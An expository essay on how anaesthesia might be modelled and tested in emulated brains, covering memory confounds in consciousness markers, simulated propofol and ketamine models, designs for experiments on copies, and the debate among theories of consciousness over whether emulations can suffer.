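### Reports, memory and circular validation

To find a marker of experience, researchers compare people who report an experience with people who report none. In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues did this for PCI with 150 people whose state they could establish from reports given at the time or after waking. They arrived at a cut-off of 0.31 and treat anyone who scores above it as conscious.

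People can report an experience after waking only if they remember it. Suppose that propofol did not stop experience and only prevented people from remembering it. Every volunteer on propofol would wake with nothing to report, and the researchers would class them all as unconscious. The researchers would then mistake any feature of the drugged brain that set these volunteers apart for a marker of unconsciousness, when it marked a failure of memory. If an anaesthetist later found the same feature in a surgical patient and concluded that the patient felt nothing, the conclusion would rest on the assumption that the volunteers had felt nothing, which the amnesia hypothesis denies.

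The problem mainly affects low readings, which are the evidence required to support the abolition hypothesis. It is less serious when the marker indicates consciousness, because a volunteer who describes a dream has remembered something, and the main doubt is when the dream happened.

Asking people sooner what they experienced helps, but even a prompt answer depends on memory lasting a few seconds. Agreement between different kinds of evidence helps more. After burst suppression, people report no experience from a period when their cortex had almost stopped working. This cortical silence is independent evidence because researchers can observe it without asking anyone, but its link to experience still rests on what they have learned from people who could report.

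A better test would use people who are conscious but will remember nothing later. Researchers could measure PCI in patients who talk under midazolam and in forearm responders while they are answering. If PCI measures experience, it should be high in both groups. If it were low, it would probably be measuring something closer to memory, and low values under propofol would no longer support the claim that the drug abolishes experience. A high result would rule out the simplest memory explanation, but researchers would still have to show that the finding applies to patients who can't answer.

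## What would have to be switched off in an emulated brain

Anaesthetic drugs each change many things in the brain at once. Someone running an emulation could instead change any single number in the program and leave the rest alone, but they would first have to work out which numbers matter.

### Virtual painkillers

The philosopher Anders Sandberg proposed a principle of analogy in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), starting from the question of how to treat virtual laboratory animals. According to BioEdge, the principle is that people should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original brain, and treat it accordingly. Pinching an emulated mouse's tail would then be as cruel as pinching a real one's. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems.

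Sandberg offers the principle as a precaution, because he expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it. The principle is a good reason to assume that an emulation can be in pain, but a much weaker reason to assume that a simulated drug has stopped the pain. Taken literally, it does imply that a faithful copy of propofol would affect the emulation as propofol affects the patient. But a researcher who relies on this is no longer being cautious, because the emulation suffers if the copy is not faithful.

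He thinks virtual painkillers could be far better than real ones. "You literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain," he said in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*. This is easy for a pinched tail, because the pinch enters the program as a number passed from the simulated skin to a sensory neuron, and a programmer can set that number to zero. It is harder in experiments on chronic pain or depression, because the researchers have changed the brain itself and there is no signal at the skin to leave out.

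A painkiller also doesn't relieve fear or boredom. Sandberg worried about boredom too, according to io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, which covers an earlier talk in which he proposed painkillers for virtual mice. An anaesthetic that stopped all experience would prevent every kind of suffering.

Sandberg did not specify the settings. The table lists some candidates, inferred from what drugs, sleep and injury do to living brains. Nobody has tried any of them on an emulation that might have experiences.

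| Setting changed | Human state it resembles | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Signals to the simulated muscles set to zero | Paralysis by curare | All experience, including pain |
| Long-term learning rate set to zero | Amnesia under midazolam | All experience, including pain |
| Signals from the simulated senses set to zero | Spinal or other regional block | Thought, fear, dreams, pain that starts in the brain |
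| Activity reduced in circuits for unpleasantness | Morphine | Sensation, thought, perhaps fear |
| GABA conductance or its duration increased | Propofol, sevoflurane | Dreams at light settings, perhaps nothing at deep ones |
| NMDA conductance reduced | Ketamine | Vivid dreams |
| Potassium leak increased | Deep sleep, part of the effect of volatile gases | Dreams at light settings |
| Dendrites uncoupled from cell bodies, or feedback weakened | One part of the effect of several anaesthetics | Early responses to the senses, possibly dreams |
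| Program paused | None | Nothing until the program resumes |

### Movement, the senses and unpleasantness

Cutting the signals to the muscles would be the worst choice, since it would hide suffering without relieving it. It would hide less in an emulation than in a patient, though, because the programmer could still read the motor neurons' spikes and see what the emulation was trying to do. Dennett suggested doing something similar with electrodes in a paralysed patient's nerves.

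Cutting off a waking emulation's senses would leave it awake, like a person who suddenly couldn't see, hear or feel their own body, and it might well panic. A volunteer who dreams under dexmedetomidine, by contrast, is unaware of sounds that still reach the brain, because the drug has changed the brain's state. To copy the dreamer, the programmer would also have to imitate the drug's effect inside the brain, for example by lowering simulated noradrenaline. Even then, pain could arise without any input from the body, as it does in people who feel pain in an amputated limb.

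Reducing unpleasantness is attractive because the rest of the emulation could go on working. A virtual rat could still notice a pinch, learn from it and move away, which is what many experiments require. But the regions involved, the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, also help start a response to important events. Reducing their activity might leave the animal passive but still miserable. The theory of anaesthetic depersonalisation faces the same doubt.

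Simulating morphine's action at its receptors would be a better-supported choice, since patients on morphine can say that the pain no longer bothers them. But the modellers would need a separate map of those receptors and recordings of how they affect each type of cell.

### Why a memory switch is not an anaesthetic

An emulation's memory would be much easier to control than a patient's. Let *x* stand for everything in the emulation that changes from moment to moment, such as voltages and open channels, and let *w* stand for the lasting strengths of its connections. Then

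d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *w*)

d*w*/d*t* = *ηg*(*x*, *w*)

Here *f* is the rule for how present activity produces the next moment's activity, *g* is the rule for how activity changes the connections, and *η* is the learning rate. A programmer can stop the emulation from forming long-term memories by setting *η* to zero, which keeps the connections fixed.

But *η* does not appear in the first equation. At the moment of the change, *x* and *w* have the same values as before, so d*x*/d*t* is the same too. A difference develops only as the connections no longer change as they would have. After a short time *t*, each connection differs by about *ηgt*, and the activity differs by about ½*η*(∂*f*/∂*w*)*gt*², where ∂*f*/∂*w* measures how strongly the activity depends on the connections.

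Suppose that learning would have strengthened a connection by 1 per cent over a minute. A tenth of a second after the programmer turns learning off, the connection is less than 0.002 per cent weaker than it would have been. If someone pinches the simulated tail in that time, the resulting activity is almost the same as it would have been with learning on. Any pain that depends on that activity therefore still occurs, although the emulation won't remember it.

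Networks of spiking neurons can be chaotic, so a tiny difference in one connection may eventually change the timing of every spike. The emulation would then have a different stream of ordinary activity, which is no reason to expect its experience to stop. Some synapses also strengthen or weaken for a fraction of a second after each spike. These brief changes belong in *x* because they shape the activity of the next moments, and freezing them too might disrupt thought as well as memory. People who can no longer form lasting memories still feel pain, which is hard to reconcile with the view that experience partly consists in lasting changes to synapses.

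Midazolam is only a rough human equivalent of the emulation's memory switch, because it blocks memory by strengthening inhibition, which also changes the activity *x*. The switch would separate memory from experience more cleanly than any drug can, so it would be a purer version of Dennett's amnestic.

Restoring a saved copy after the experiment has the same flaw. According to Live Science, Sandberg considers it an open question whether a human emulation may volunteer for very painful experiments, knowing that staff will delete the suffering copy and replace it with a backup. Consent might make the experiment permissible, but the copy would still feel the pain before it was deleted.

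### Conductances and the firing of one neuron

To change the activity itself, a programmer can change what drives it. The voltage of a simulated neuron depends on its conductances, which measure how easily current flows through each class of channel. Every class pulls the voltage towards its own reversal potential. If the conductances stay constant, the voltage settles at a weighted average:

*V* = (*g*<sub>L</sub>*E*<sub>L</sub> + *g*<sub>E</sub>*E*<sub>E</sub> + *g*<sub>I</sub>*E*<sub>I</sub>) / (*g*<sub>L</sub> + *g*<sub>E</sub> + *g*<sub>I</sub>)

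The subscripts stand for leak, excitation and inhibition. With invented but plausible values of 10, 8 and 10 nanosiemens for the conductances and −70, 0 and −75 millivolts for the reversal potentials, the voltage would settle at −1,450/28, or −51.8 millivolts. If the neuron fires above −55 millivolts, it fires repeatedly.

| Change to the neuron | Voltage it settles at |
|---|---:|
| None | −51.8 mV |
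| Inhibitory conductance tripled to 30 nS, as a crude propofol | −61.5 mV |
| Excitatory conductance cut to 6 nS, as a crude ketamine | −55.8 mV |
| Extra potassium leak of 3 nS with a reversal potential of −90 mV | −55.5 mV |

All three changes silence the neuron. Tripling the inhibition is more than enough, since a 45 per cent increase would bring the voltage down to the threshold. In people, however, ketamine often produces vivid dreams, while some volunteers on propofol have nothing to report. One cell can't explain that difference, which must come from how the drugs change the activity of the network, including the inhibitory cells, which also receive inhibition and may fall silent themselves.

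Real cortical neurons also receive constantly fluctuating input. Even when a neuron's average voltage is below the threshold, it fires whenever a fluctuation carries the voltage across, so increasing inhibition usually makes it fire less often instead of stopping it. Enough inhibition would silence nearly the whole cortex. This would be the counterpart of a flat EEG, the state in which the evidence that humans lose experience is strongest. But an emulation with a silent cortex would be little more useful to most experimenters than a paused one.

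### Dendrites and feedback

A more selective approach would leave the neurons firing but interfere with how they combine signals. A model can represent a pyramidal cell as two compartments, one for the cell body and one for the far end of the dendrite. The current between them is *g*<sub>c</sub>(*V*<sub>d</sub> − *V*<sub>s</sub>), where *V*<sub>d</sub> and *V*<sub>s</sub> are the voltages of the dendrite and the cell body and *g*<sub>c</sub> is the strength of the coupling. Reducing *g*<sub>c</sub> would imitate the uncoupling that Suzuki and Larkum found in anaesthetised mice. A programmer could also weaken only the connections that carry feedback from later cortical areas to earlier ones.

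Either change might cut the emulation off from its surroundings without stopping its activity. It is very uncertain whether it would also stop experience, because ketamine appears to have both effects and often leaves people dreaming.

An emulation could let researchers change only the dendritic coupling. No drug does this in a human brain, so no one has reported what it is like. Propofol affects many things at once, but there are thousands of reports from people who have had it. The more precisely a setting isolates one mechanism, the less human evidence there is about its effect on experience. For a first attempt, crudely imitating all of a drug's effects would probably be safer than changing a single mechanism.

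### Stopping the clock

Pausing the program stops *x* as well as *w*. If experience depends on activity changing from one moment to the next, the emulation has none during the pause. When the program resumes, *x* has the value it had before, so the emulation would notice no gap and any pain it was in would continue. Pausing therefore only postpones suffering, though someone could fix the cause in the meantime.

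Slowing the program down would not work as an anaesthetic either. If each simulated second takes an hour to compute, the emulation still goes through the same sequence of states, so a simulated minute of pain presumably still feels like a minute.

A pause could also be permanent. In a talk covered by io9, Sandberg asked when people should shut down an emulation, and whether they might store it indefinitely instead. These questions are more about death than anaesthesia, but a laboratory that dealt with distress by pausing its emulations would soon have to answer them.

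### Simulations of propofol

Researchers have been simulating anaesthetics for years, mostly to explain the EEG under anaesthesia. Their models are the closest we have to a tested set of parameters, although none emulates a particular brain.

*Thalamocortical control of propofol phase-amplitude coupling* (Soplata, McCarthy and colleagues, 2017) simulates a small piece of thalamus with 50 relay cells and 50 inhibitory cells. It models a low dose of propofol by doubling both the maximum conductance of the GABA<sub>A</sub> synapses and the time the inhibition takes to decay, and a high dose by tripling both. Without the drug, the cells fall silent, but with either dose they fire in a steady alpha rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles a second, like the one in the EEG of patients on propofol.

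So stronger inhibition made these neurons fire more, the opposite of what happens in the single-neuron example. The relay cells have a calcium channel that becomes available only after their voltage has been low for a while. Under propofol, the inhibitory cells lower the relay cells' voltage enough to make the channel available, and the relay cells fire a burst as they recover. The burst excites the inhibitory cells, which lower the voltage again. In the drug-free model, another current eventually keeps the voltage from falling far enough, so a similar rhythm appears only in short spells, like the spindles of ordinary sleep.

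A later model adds a cortex and the influence of the brainstem. In *Rapid thalamocortical network switching mediated by cortical synchronization underlies propofol-induced EEG signatures*, Soplata, Adam and colleagues (2022; final version 2023) found that the model switches every few seconds between two states. In one, the thalamus fires continuously in the alpha or low beta range. In the other, the thalamus and cortex repeatedly fall silent together, and alpha waves appear at the peaks of the slow wave. The first state predominates near the loss of consciousness, and the second takes up more time as the dose rises, which matches the changes in patients' EEGs. The team proposes that the periods when both regions are silent contribute to unconsciousness. ModelDB, a public library of neural models, lists changes in neuromodulators as part of the simulation.

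Other groups also found that changing GABA inhibition alone was not enough. *Cellular and neurochemical basis of sleep stages in the thalamocortical network* (2016) reproduced propofol's EEG by lengthening GABA inhibition and reducing the effects of acetylcholine and histamine, two transmitters that help keep the brain awake. A programmer who changed only the GABA synapses of an emulation might therefore produce a state that no patient has ever been in.

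There is also no agreed dose. *An in silico cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic testbed* (2026) represents propofol by multiplying both the conductance and the decay time by four. The total inhibition from one synaptic event is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so the 2026 model multiplies inhibition by about 16, while the 2017 model's low and high doses multiply it by about 4 and 9. These factors needn't match, because the models have different circuits and starting values, but nobody could safely copy one into an emulation without further checks.

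A setting that works at a light dose can also fail badly at a higher one. Noroozbabaee, Steyn-Ross and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Hindriks and van Putten model for propofol anesthesia*, examined a well-known model that gives realistic delta and alpha waves when GABA inhibition lasts moderately longer. When they lengthened the inhibition further, the simulated cortex's firing rate jumped to about 250 spikes a second and stayed there. Turning up that anaesthetic in an emulation could produce something more like a seizure than sleep.

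### Whole-brain models

In *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025) modelled the entire human cortex as 68 regions. They derived equations for the average activity of a network of 10,000 simulated neurons and used those equations for every region. They then linked the regions according to brain scans of real connections.

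The simulated states differ in three parameters. Two are how long inhibitory and excitatory conductances take to decay after a spike. The third is adaptation, a current that builds up each time an excitatory neuron fires and makes that neuron less likely to fire again.

| Simulated state | Inhibitory decay | Excitatory decay | Adaptation | PCI compared with waking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Waking | 5 ms | 5 ms | 5 pA | – |
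| Propofol or similar | 7 ms | 5 ms | 30 pA | Lower |
| NMDA blocker | 5 ms | 3.75 ms | 30 pA | Lower |
| Deep sleep | 5 ms | 5 ms | 120 pA | Lower |

These small changes have a large effect because they remove one of the network's stable states. With the waking values, the network can stay active indefinitely after a brief stimulus. When inhibition lasts 7 milliseconds instead of 5, the activity dies out unless outside input keeps driving the network. With that input, the network switches on and off, producing slow waves. Adaptation builds up while the neurons fire until the active state collapses, then fades during the silence until the network can become active again.

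Sacha and colleagues checked the model by comparing correlations in activity between regions with the anatomical connections between those regions. The correlations matched the connections more closely under simulated propofol and in simulated sleep than in waking, but not under the simulated NMDA blocker. Scans of real people showed the same pattern. As a second check, the team stimulated one frontal region of the model and calculated the perturbational complexity index from the response. The index was lower under both drugs and in sleep than in waking.

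The second check exposes a problem, because volunteers who were unresponsive on ketamine had a high PCI, whereas the model's NMDA blocker lowers it. The team compared the model with recordings from people on midazolam, xenon and propofol. Xenon also blocks NMDA receptors and lowers PCI, so the simulated drug looks more like xenon than ketamine. It might also correspond to deeper ketamine anaesthesia, in which cortical activity becomes slower and simpler. Either way, someone who used this setting to simulate ketamine would get a low PCI, suggesting unconsciousness, for a state in which many people have vivid experiences.

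One possible reason is that the model has no separate NMDA conductance. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, it pools NMDA receptors with AMPA receptors, which carry most fast excitation. Shortening the pooled conductance therefore weakens excitation in general. Simulated anaesthesia also involves more adaptation than simulated waking, so the whole-brain comparison does not isolate the receptor's effect.

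Reducing the potassium leak appears to have the opposite effect to an anaesthetic. *A class of mean-field models to bridge molecular to brain scales* (Destexhe, 2026) describes a version of the model for psilocybin, a psychedelic that makes neurons more excitable by closing potassium leak channels. Reducing the leak made the simulated activity stronger and more complex, as in people who take the drug.

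Some whole-brain models do not represent the drug. *Comprehensive profiling of anaesthetised brain dynamics across phylogeny* (2025) varies one number that scales every connection between regions. The models in *A Virtual Clinical Trial of Psychedelics* (2025) treat each region as an abstract oscillator fitted to brain scans, and their responses to a simulated disturbance differ between anaesthesia and the psychedelic state. Such models can help classify brain states, but they give little guidance on which receptors to change in an emulation.

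### Why a matching EEG is not enough

The 2017 thalamus model is the simplest example of why a realistic EEG doesn't prove that experience has stopped. A hundred simulated cells reproduced the alpha rhythm seen under propofol, but hardly anyone would say that those cells were conscious before the drug. A model can therefore reproduce a sign of anaesthesia without having any of the experience that anaesthesia is supposed to remove.

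An emulation that did have experiences could show the same sign without losing them. Some patients in isolated forearm tests obeyed commands while their EEGs showed the alpha and delta waves typical of anaesthesia, so the pattern can hardly guarantee that a copy of a patient's brain is unconscious.

Different changes can also produce similar waves. Wang, Steyn-Ross and colleagues (2015), in *EEG slow-wave mediates the fragmentation and coupling of cortical networks*, describe a model that produces anaesthetic-like slow waves when gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons) weaken. This is a different intervention from prolonging GABA inhibition. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* makes the general point that agreement at the level of the whole brain does not identify a unique molecular cause. Two settings that look alike on a simulated EEG might leave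 quite different activity in the network, and perhaps different experiences.

Destexhe describes the model's weaker response to stimulation as disconnection from external inputs. That is a fair description of the simulated activity and fits the biological evidence that anaesthetics cut the brain off from the outside world, but it is no reason to think that dreaming would stop.

A matching EEG is still useful as a minimum requirement. If an emulation given virtual propofol produced an EEG nothing like a patient's, its designers would know that the virtual drug, the emulation or both were wrong. Testing for experience is a separate problem.

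### Drug targets inside and around the neuron

Each setting so far depends on the emulation containing what the drug acts on, but most models leave out some of the structures that anaesthetics affect. Kordas cites experiments in which anaesthesia suppressed calcium signals in astrocytes, glial cells that help regulate the fluid around neurons. Volatile anaesthetics also interfere with mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff and the physicist Roger Penrose think that anaesthetics stop experience by acting on microtubules, the protein tubes that form part of the cell's skeleton, though few neuroscientists accept this.

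A model without astrocytes has no parameter for their calcium. A model like Shiu's fly brain, which treats each neuron as a single point, has no dendritic coupling to reduce. Researchers might instead impose the drug's effect on firing directly. They would record how neurons in living tissue respond to the same inputs with and without the drug, then adjust the simulated neurons' thresholds and conductances until their responses changed in the same way.

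Whether imposing the change in firing would be enough depends on what experience requires. If experience depends only on how neurons fire and influence one another, the cause of the change shouldn't matter, and imposing it would work as well as producing it with a simulated astrocyte. If Hameroff and Penrose are right that experience arises in the microtubules, imposing the change might not stop experience. But an emulation without microtubules would then presumably have no experience and would not need an anaesthetic.

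The more practical worry is that an imposed effect may be right on average but wrong from moment to moment. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* describes an example from the modelling work behind Sacha's whole-brain simulation. An early version built adaptation into a fixed curve relating each neuron's input to its output. It gave roughly the right firing rates for steady input, but after a stimulus it missed a dip in voltage that lasts hundreds of milliseconds in the full network. The dip appeared only when the modellers let adaptation build up and fade as a separate variable.

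An anaesthetic that works partly through glia or the cell's energy supply could have slow effects of this kind. Neurons that had been very active might respond to the drug differently from those that had been quiet, and a fixed change to their thresholds would not capture this. The imposed anaesthetic might then work in the calm conditions in which researchers calibrated it but fail during an experiment that caused intense activity, as severe pain would.

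## Testing whether an emulated brain's anaesthetic works

A surgical patient goes through an operation once, and the drugs that might stop the experience also interfere with the memory of it. With an emulation, an experimenter could save the complete state and rerun it as often as they liked, read every simulated voltage and connection, and keep memory working while an anaesthetic changed the rest of the brain. Nobody has done this experiment, and it would need an emulated human brain because the worm and fly models can't answer questions. Its predicted results are inferred from work on patients and volunteers.

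### Four copies of one brain

The simplest design uses four copies of one saved state. Two receive the anaesthetic setting and two stay awake. In each pair, one copy can form lasting memories and the other can't.

1. The experimenter saves the emulation while it is awake and calm, and loads four copies.
2. They switch on the anaesthetic in two copies, and set the learning rate to zero in one anaesthetised copy and one awake copy.
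3. They run all four for five simulated minutes. Each copy hears the same story and feels the same light touches on one hand.
4. They remove the anaesthetic, restore normal learning everywhere, and immediately ask each copy what it last experienced and what came before that. Only then do they mention the story or the touches.

A normal learning rate may not be enough to preserve memory, because an anaesthetic can also disturb the circuits that form memories. Mice bred without the alpha-5 receptor subunit could still learn under etomidate, although the drug sedated them. The programmer could imitate this by keeping the simulated drug from acting on receptors that contain this subunit in both anaesthetised copies, so that the copies differ only in their learning rate.

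Even with learning turned off, ongoing neural activity can hold a phrase for a few seconds, so a copy that is awake but can't form lasting memories should still recall the end of the story.

| Anaesthetic | Lasting memory | Abolition predicts a report of | Amnesia predicts a report of | Disconnection predicts a report of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | The story and touches | The story and touches | The story and touches |
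| Off | Off | Their last few seconds | Their last few seconds | Their last few seconds |
| On | On | Nothing | The story and touches | A dream, without the story or touches |
| On | Off | Nothing | Their last few seconds at most | The last few seconds of a dream at most |

The anaesthetised copy with its memory left on is the most useful for telling the three hypotheses apart. The awake copies show whether the memory switch works and whether the emulation can answer at all. The anaesthetised copy with its memory switched off is much like an ordinary patient, and any of the hypotheses could explain why it has nothing to report.

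The experimenter can nevertheless learn about this copy from its anaesthetised twin. The learning rate does not directly affect present activity, so if the program gives both copies the same random noise, their activity will be nearly the same at first. If the twin with memory describes the beginning of the story, the one without memory very probably heard it too. No test on a patient can provide this kind of evidence about an experience that left no trace. The copies' activity may diverge over five minutes, but the experimenter can compare the recordings to see by how much.

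The copy that couldn't store memories under anaesthesia also helps to identify dreams invented on waking. If it reports dreaming of a long holiday, it probably made up the story as it woke, because it couldn't have stored it earlier. If only the other copy reports such a dream, the memory probably formed before waking. This would help to date the dream, but it wouldn't rule out Dennett's suggestion that a brain might store a finished story without experiencing it.

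An emulation would also improve on serial awakening, in which each waking disturbs the rest of the session. The experimenter could let one anaesthetised copy run undisturbed, duplicate it every 30 seconds and wake only the duplicates. The experimenter could also switch off the anaesthetic in a single time step. The simulated brain might still need a while to recover, but it would have less time for a new dream than a brain in which a drug wears off slowly.

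### Two clinical tests in software

To imitate the isolated forearm technique, the experimenter would leave the signals to one simulated hand intact and ask the copy to squeeze. No cuff would numb the hand, so the questions could continue throughout the session. The experimenter could also run an identical copy that hears no command. If only the questioned copy's activity changes abruptly towards a waking pattern, the command probably woke it.

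The same method could test Pandit's theory that paralysis rouses the brain. The experimenter would run one saved state with and without a simulated muscle relaxant, keeping the anaesthetic and the commands the same.

A still hand would be as hard to interpret in an emulation as it is in a patient. Reading the emulation's motor neurons would reveal an attempt to move that never reached the hand, but it would not reveal an experience that led to no attempt to move.

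The second test is to apply a standard pulse to the cortex and measure how complex the response is, as in the perturbational complexity index. The experimenter could run the emulation twice from the same state with the same noise, once with the pulse and once without, and subtract one recording from the other instead of averaging the responses to hundreds of pulses. In a chaotic network the two runs would diverge even after a trivial pulse, so the experimenter would have to keep the recording short, or repeat the test with different noise and look for a consistent response.

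Sacha and colleagues did something similar with their model of the cortex. They ran 60 simulations in each state, reusing the same set of noise sequences. Scores under the propofol-like setting and the NMDA blocker did not differ significantly, whereas scores under propofol and ketamine do differ in people. An experimenter should therefore check that the emulation gives a high score under simulated ketamine before trusting a low one. Even then, the cut-off would come from human reports, which depend on memory.

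### Why a blank report is weak evidence

If an anaesthetised copy accurately describes the story, the anaesthetic has almost certainly failed. If the copy reports nothing, that is much weaker evidence that the anaesthetic worked, because forming a memory may require integration, as experience does. To store an episode, the hippocampus presumably needs fairly organised input from many parts of the cortex. An anaesthetic that disrupts communication between those parts could prevent storage even when the learning rate is normal. If experience needs less integration than memory does, there may be doses at which the copy feels something it can't store.

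As a partial check, the programmer could feed an artificial pattern directly into the hippocampus during the anaesthetic and test later whether the copy recognises it. Recognition would show that the hippocampus could still store information, but not that the cortex was sending it anything to store.

Experience may also become too faint for people to report. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, think that someone who wakes from dreamless sleep with nothing to report may still have had a little experience, just as matter one degree above absolute zero still contains some heat. They think this experience may be slight compared with waking life, but a person having it would not be strictly unconscious.

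An experimenter who read every variable in the emulation could know when each neuron fired and still not know which patterns of firing amount to experience. A supporter of global workspace theory would look for a broadcast across the brain, and a supporter of recurrent processing theory for a sustained exchange within the sensory cortex. An emulation would let researchers measure both far more completely than they can in a patient. Finding neither would be better evidence that the anaesthetic had abolished experience than a blank report alone, but it would still depend on those theories.

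### When the test hurts the subject

If the anaesthetic fails, the copies may suffer during the test, and the four-way experiment would need 240 copies to give 60 runs in each condition. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, hold that two physically distinct systems with the relevant organisation are two instances of the conscious process, just as two similar brains are not one person. On that view, any suffering would occur separately in each copy. It is less clear whether an exact rerun on the same machine should also count separately, but a cautious experimenter would count it.

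A painful stimulus would be worst for the awake copies, which have no protection from it, and this is a good reason to begin with a story and light touches. If the anaesthetic passes those tests and the experimenter still needs to test pain, they can leave out the awake copies, start with the mildest pain that would be informative, and stop at the first sign of failure.

Even a painless test could frighten a copy that understands what it is, or confuse one that keeps losing track of the last few minutes. How the copy is treated after the test also matters. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma, whose makers repeatedly erase her memory, return her to earlier states and delete her copies. They argue that deleting a copy plausibly wrongs a person, and that saving backups creates more people who may later be destroyed. The makers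 also cannot compensate one copy for its pain by giving another copy pleasure.

Consent would help, but Bradley and Saad warn that agreement at one stage doesn't guarantee agreement later. The person whose brain was scanned might volunteer, but the copy might change its mind once the test begins, so the experimenter would need to give it a way to stop the test.

Bradley and Saad also point out that Emma's makers have an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering rather than suffering itself. A memory switch would be an easy way to prevent only the appearance, which is a strong reason for someone outside the laboratory to check the anaesthetic. In their 2024 preprint, they mention a supercomputer simulation of brain networks in Parkinson's disease. The researchers who built it remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike interventions on patients, have no limitations. That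 assumption may be harmless with present models, but it would be a bad one to carry over to an emulated person.

### Whether there would be anything to switch off

The experiments so far assume that an emulation can have experiences. They can't test that assumption, because a faithful emulation would give the same answers as the original person whether or not it felt anything.

We could still learn about patients from the answers. If copies of a patient's brain described an operation whenever the programmer protected their memory, this would suggest that the patient's own brain had registered the operation. That would support the amnesia hypothesis for the patient, even if the copies felt nothing.

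**Functionalists** hold that experience depends on how a system's states affect one another, not on what it is made of. They expect an emulation that preserves the right organisation to have the same experiences as the brain. They also expect an emulated anaesthetic to have the same effect as the real drug if it changes that organisation in the same way.

Kanai and Ma say that for a system to preserve the brain's organisation, its states must be real physical differences that affect what it does next, and it must respond to disturbances as the brain would. A film of a brain and a connectome stored in a file both fail this test. A table that lists the right answer to every possible question would probably fail too, because it lacks the brain's internal workings. Kanai and Ma don't claim that every digital simulation passes, only that if experience depends on this kind of organisation, any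 system that has the organisation has the experience.

Suppose that an emulation's organisation differs from the original brain's by less than *ε*, and that experience differs by at most *L* times the difference in organisation. Their experiences then differ by less than *Lε*. But *L* might be very large near the point where a person loses consciousness, since a small change there may tip the brain into a different state. An emulation could therefore match its original closely while awake and still need a different dose, so functionalism doesn't guarantee that a copied dose will work.

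**Integrated information theory** leads to a different conclusion because it ties experience to how a system's physical parts affect one another, not to the program they run. Tononi and Koch argue that a simulated brain has no more experience than a simulated star has gravity. Each transistor in the physical computer connects directly to only a few others, so they suspect that the machine would consist of many tiny systems, each with very low Φ, whatever program it ran. Switching on a simulated anaesthetic would then make no important difference, because there would be almost no experience to remove.

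*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies integrated information theory to small systems of on–off units. A basic stored-program computer reproduced another system's function exactly, but according to the theory the two did not have the same experience. This was true whichever function the computer simulated.

The calculation is only as convincing as the theory it is based on. Kanai and Ma question treating transistors as the basic units. A combination of hardware states might better reflect how the system organises itself, and using those units could change the result. They also question the theory's rule that a system can have experience at only one level of detail. Without that rule, the small systems in the hardware would not rule out a larger experience at the level of the simulated neurons.

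The theory does not require living cells. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious if its physical causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. Moving an emulation from an ordinary computer to hardware with physical, brain-like connections might therefore make an unconscious simulation conscious, and so in need of an anaesthetic.

**Biological views** also imply that an emulation on an ordinary computer feels nothing, but for other reasons. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) compares a simulated brain to a simulated rainstorm, which does not make anything wet. A simulation would be guaranteed to produce experience only if computation were sufficient for experience, which is disputed. Seth doubts that what neurons do can be separated from what keeps them alive. For example, some of their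 spikes may stop damaging chemicals from building up, and nitric oxide carries signals by diffusing freely through cell membranes.

Seth also discusses the biochemist Nick Lane's proposal that electromagnetic fields from mitochondria help to generate conscious states, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes that produce these fields. If Lane is right, changing a simulated GABA conductance would imitate some of an anaesthetic's effects, but not the disruption that causes unconsciousness. But an emulation without real mitochondria would then have no experience to abolish.

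Functionalists usually reply by imagining a person's neurons being replaced one at a time with silicon parts that respond in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour would never change, so it seems odd to suppose that their experience disappears along the way. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses gradual replacement to challenge integrated information theory as well.

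Seth replies that if experience does depend on living cells, it would change during the replacement, so assuming that it wouldn't begs the question. He also says it's unclear whether silicon parts could ever match neurons exactly, because neurons' firing depends so closely on their metabolism. He accepts that these arguments don't prove that silicon can't support experience.

Critics of the biological view ask which property of living cells matters. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel finds that supporters often don't make clear which property they mean or why it matters.

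Research on anaesthesia can't settle the dispute, because a drug such as propofol changes a brain's chemistry, its physical causal structure and its computations all at once. When a patient loses consciousness, each side can attribute the loss to the change it considers important.

### Acting without an answer

Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the chance that an emulation like Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50 per cent or more. They consider it unreasonable to put the chance that its interests are comparable to an ordinary human's below 1 per cent. These figures are judgements, and a convinced supporter of integrated information theory would choose a lower number. But even a 1 per cent chance that all 240 copies can suffer is a serious risk, much greater than the risk an airline may impose on its passengers.

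Anaesthetising an emulation that isn't conscious uses some computing time and may spoil an experiment, but failing to anaesthetise a conscious one could cause great suffering. A cautious experimenter would therefore act as if the functionalists might be right.

Researchers could combine several measures. They might first apply a deep, propofol-like setting, then cut off the simulated senses and weaken the circuits for unpleasantness. The order matters, because an awake copy could panic if its senses suddenly vanished. If each measure had a one in five chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together less than 1 per cent of the time. But one mistake in the brain map could defeat several measures at once, so the real risk would probably be higher.

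Where the experiment allows it, silencing nearly all activity is safer. This copies the state in which the case for lost experience in humans is strongest, and the experimenter can confirm it by reading every neuron. The experimenter could pause the emulation, hold each neuron's voltage well below its threshold and then resume, which would avoid a gradual passage through lighter states. Holding the voltage is better than reducing the input because, according to integrated information theory, quiet neurons can still contribute to experience unless they have been made unable to respond. On brain-like hardware, the experimenter would have to disable the physical units.

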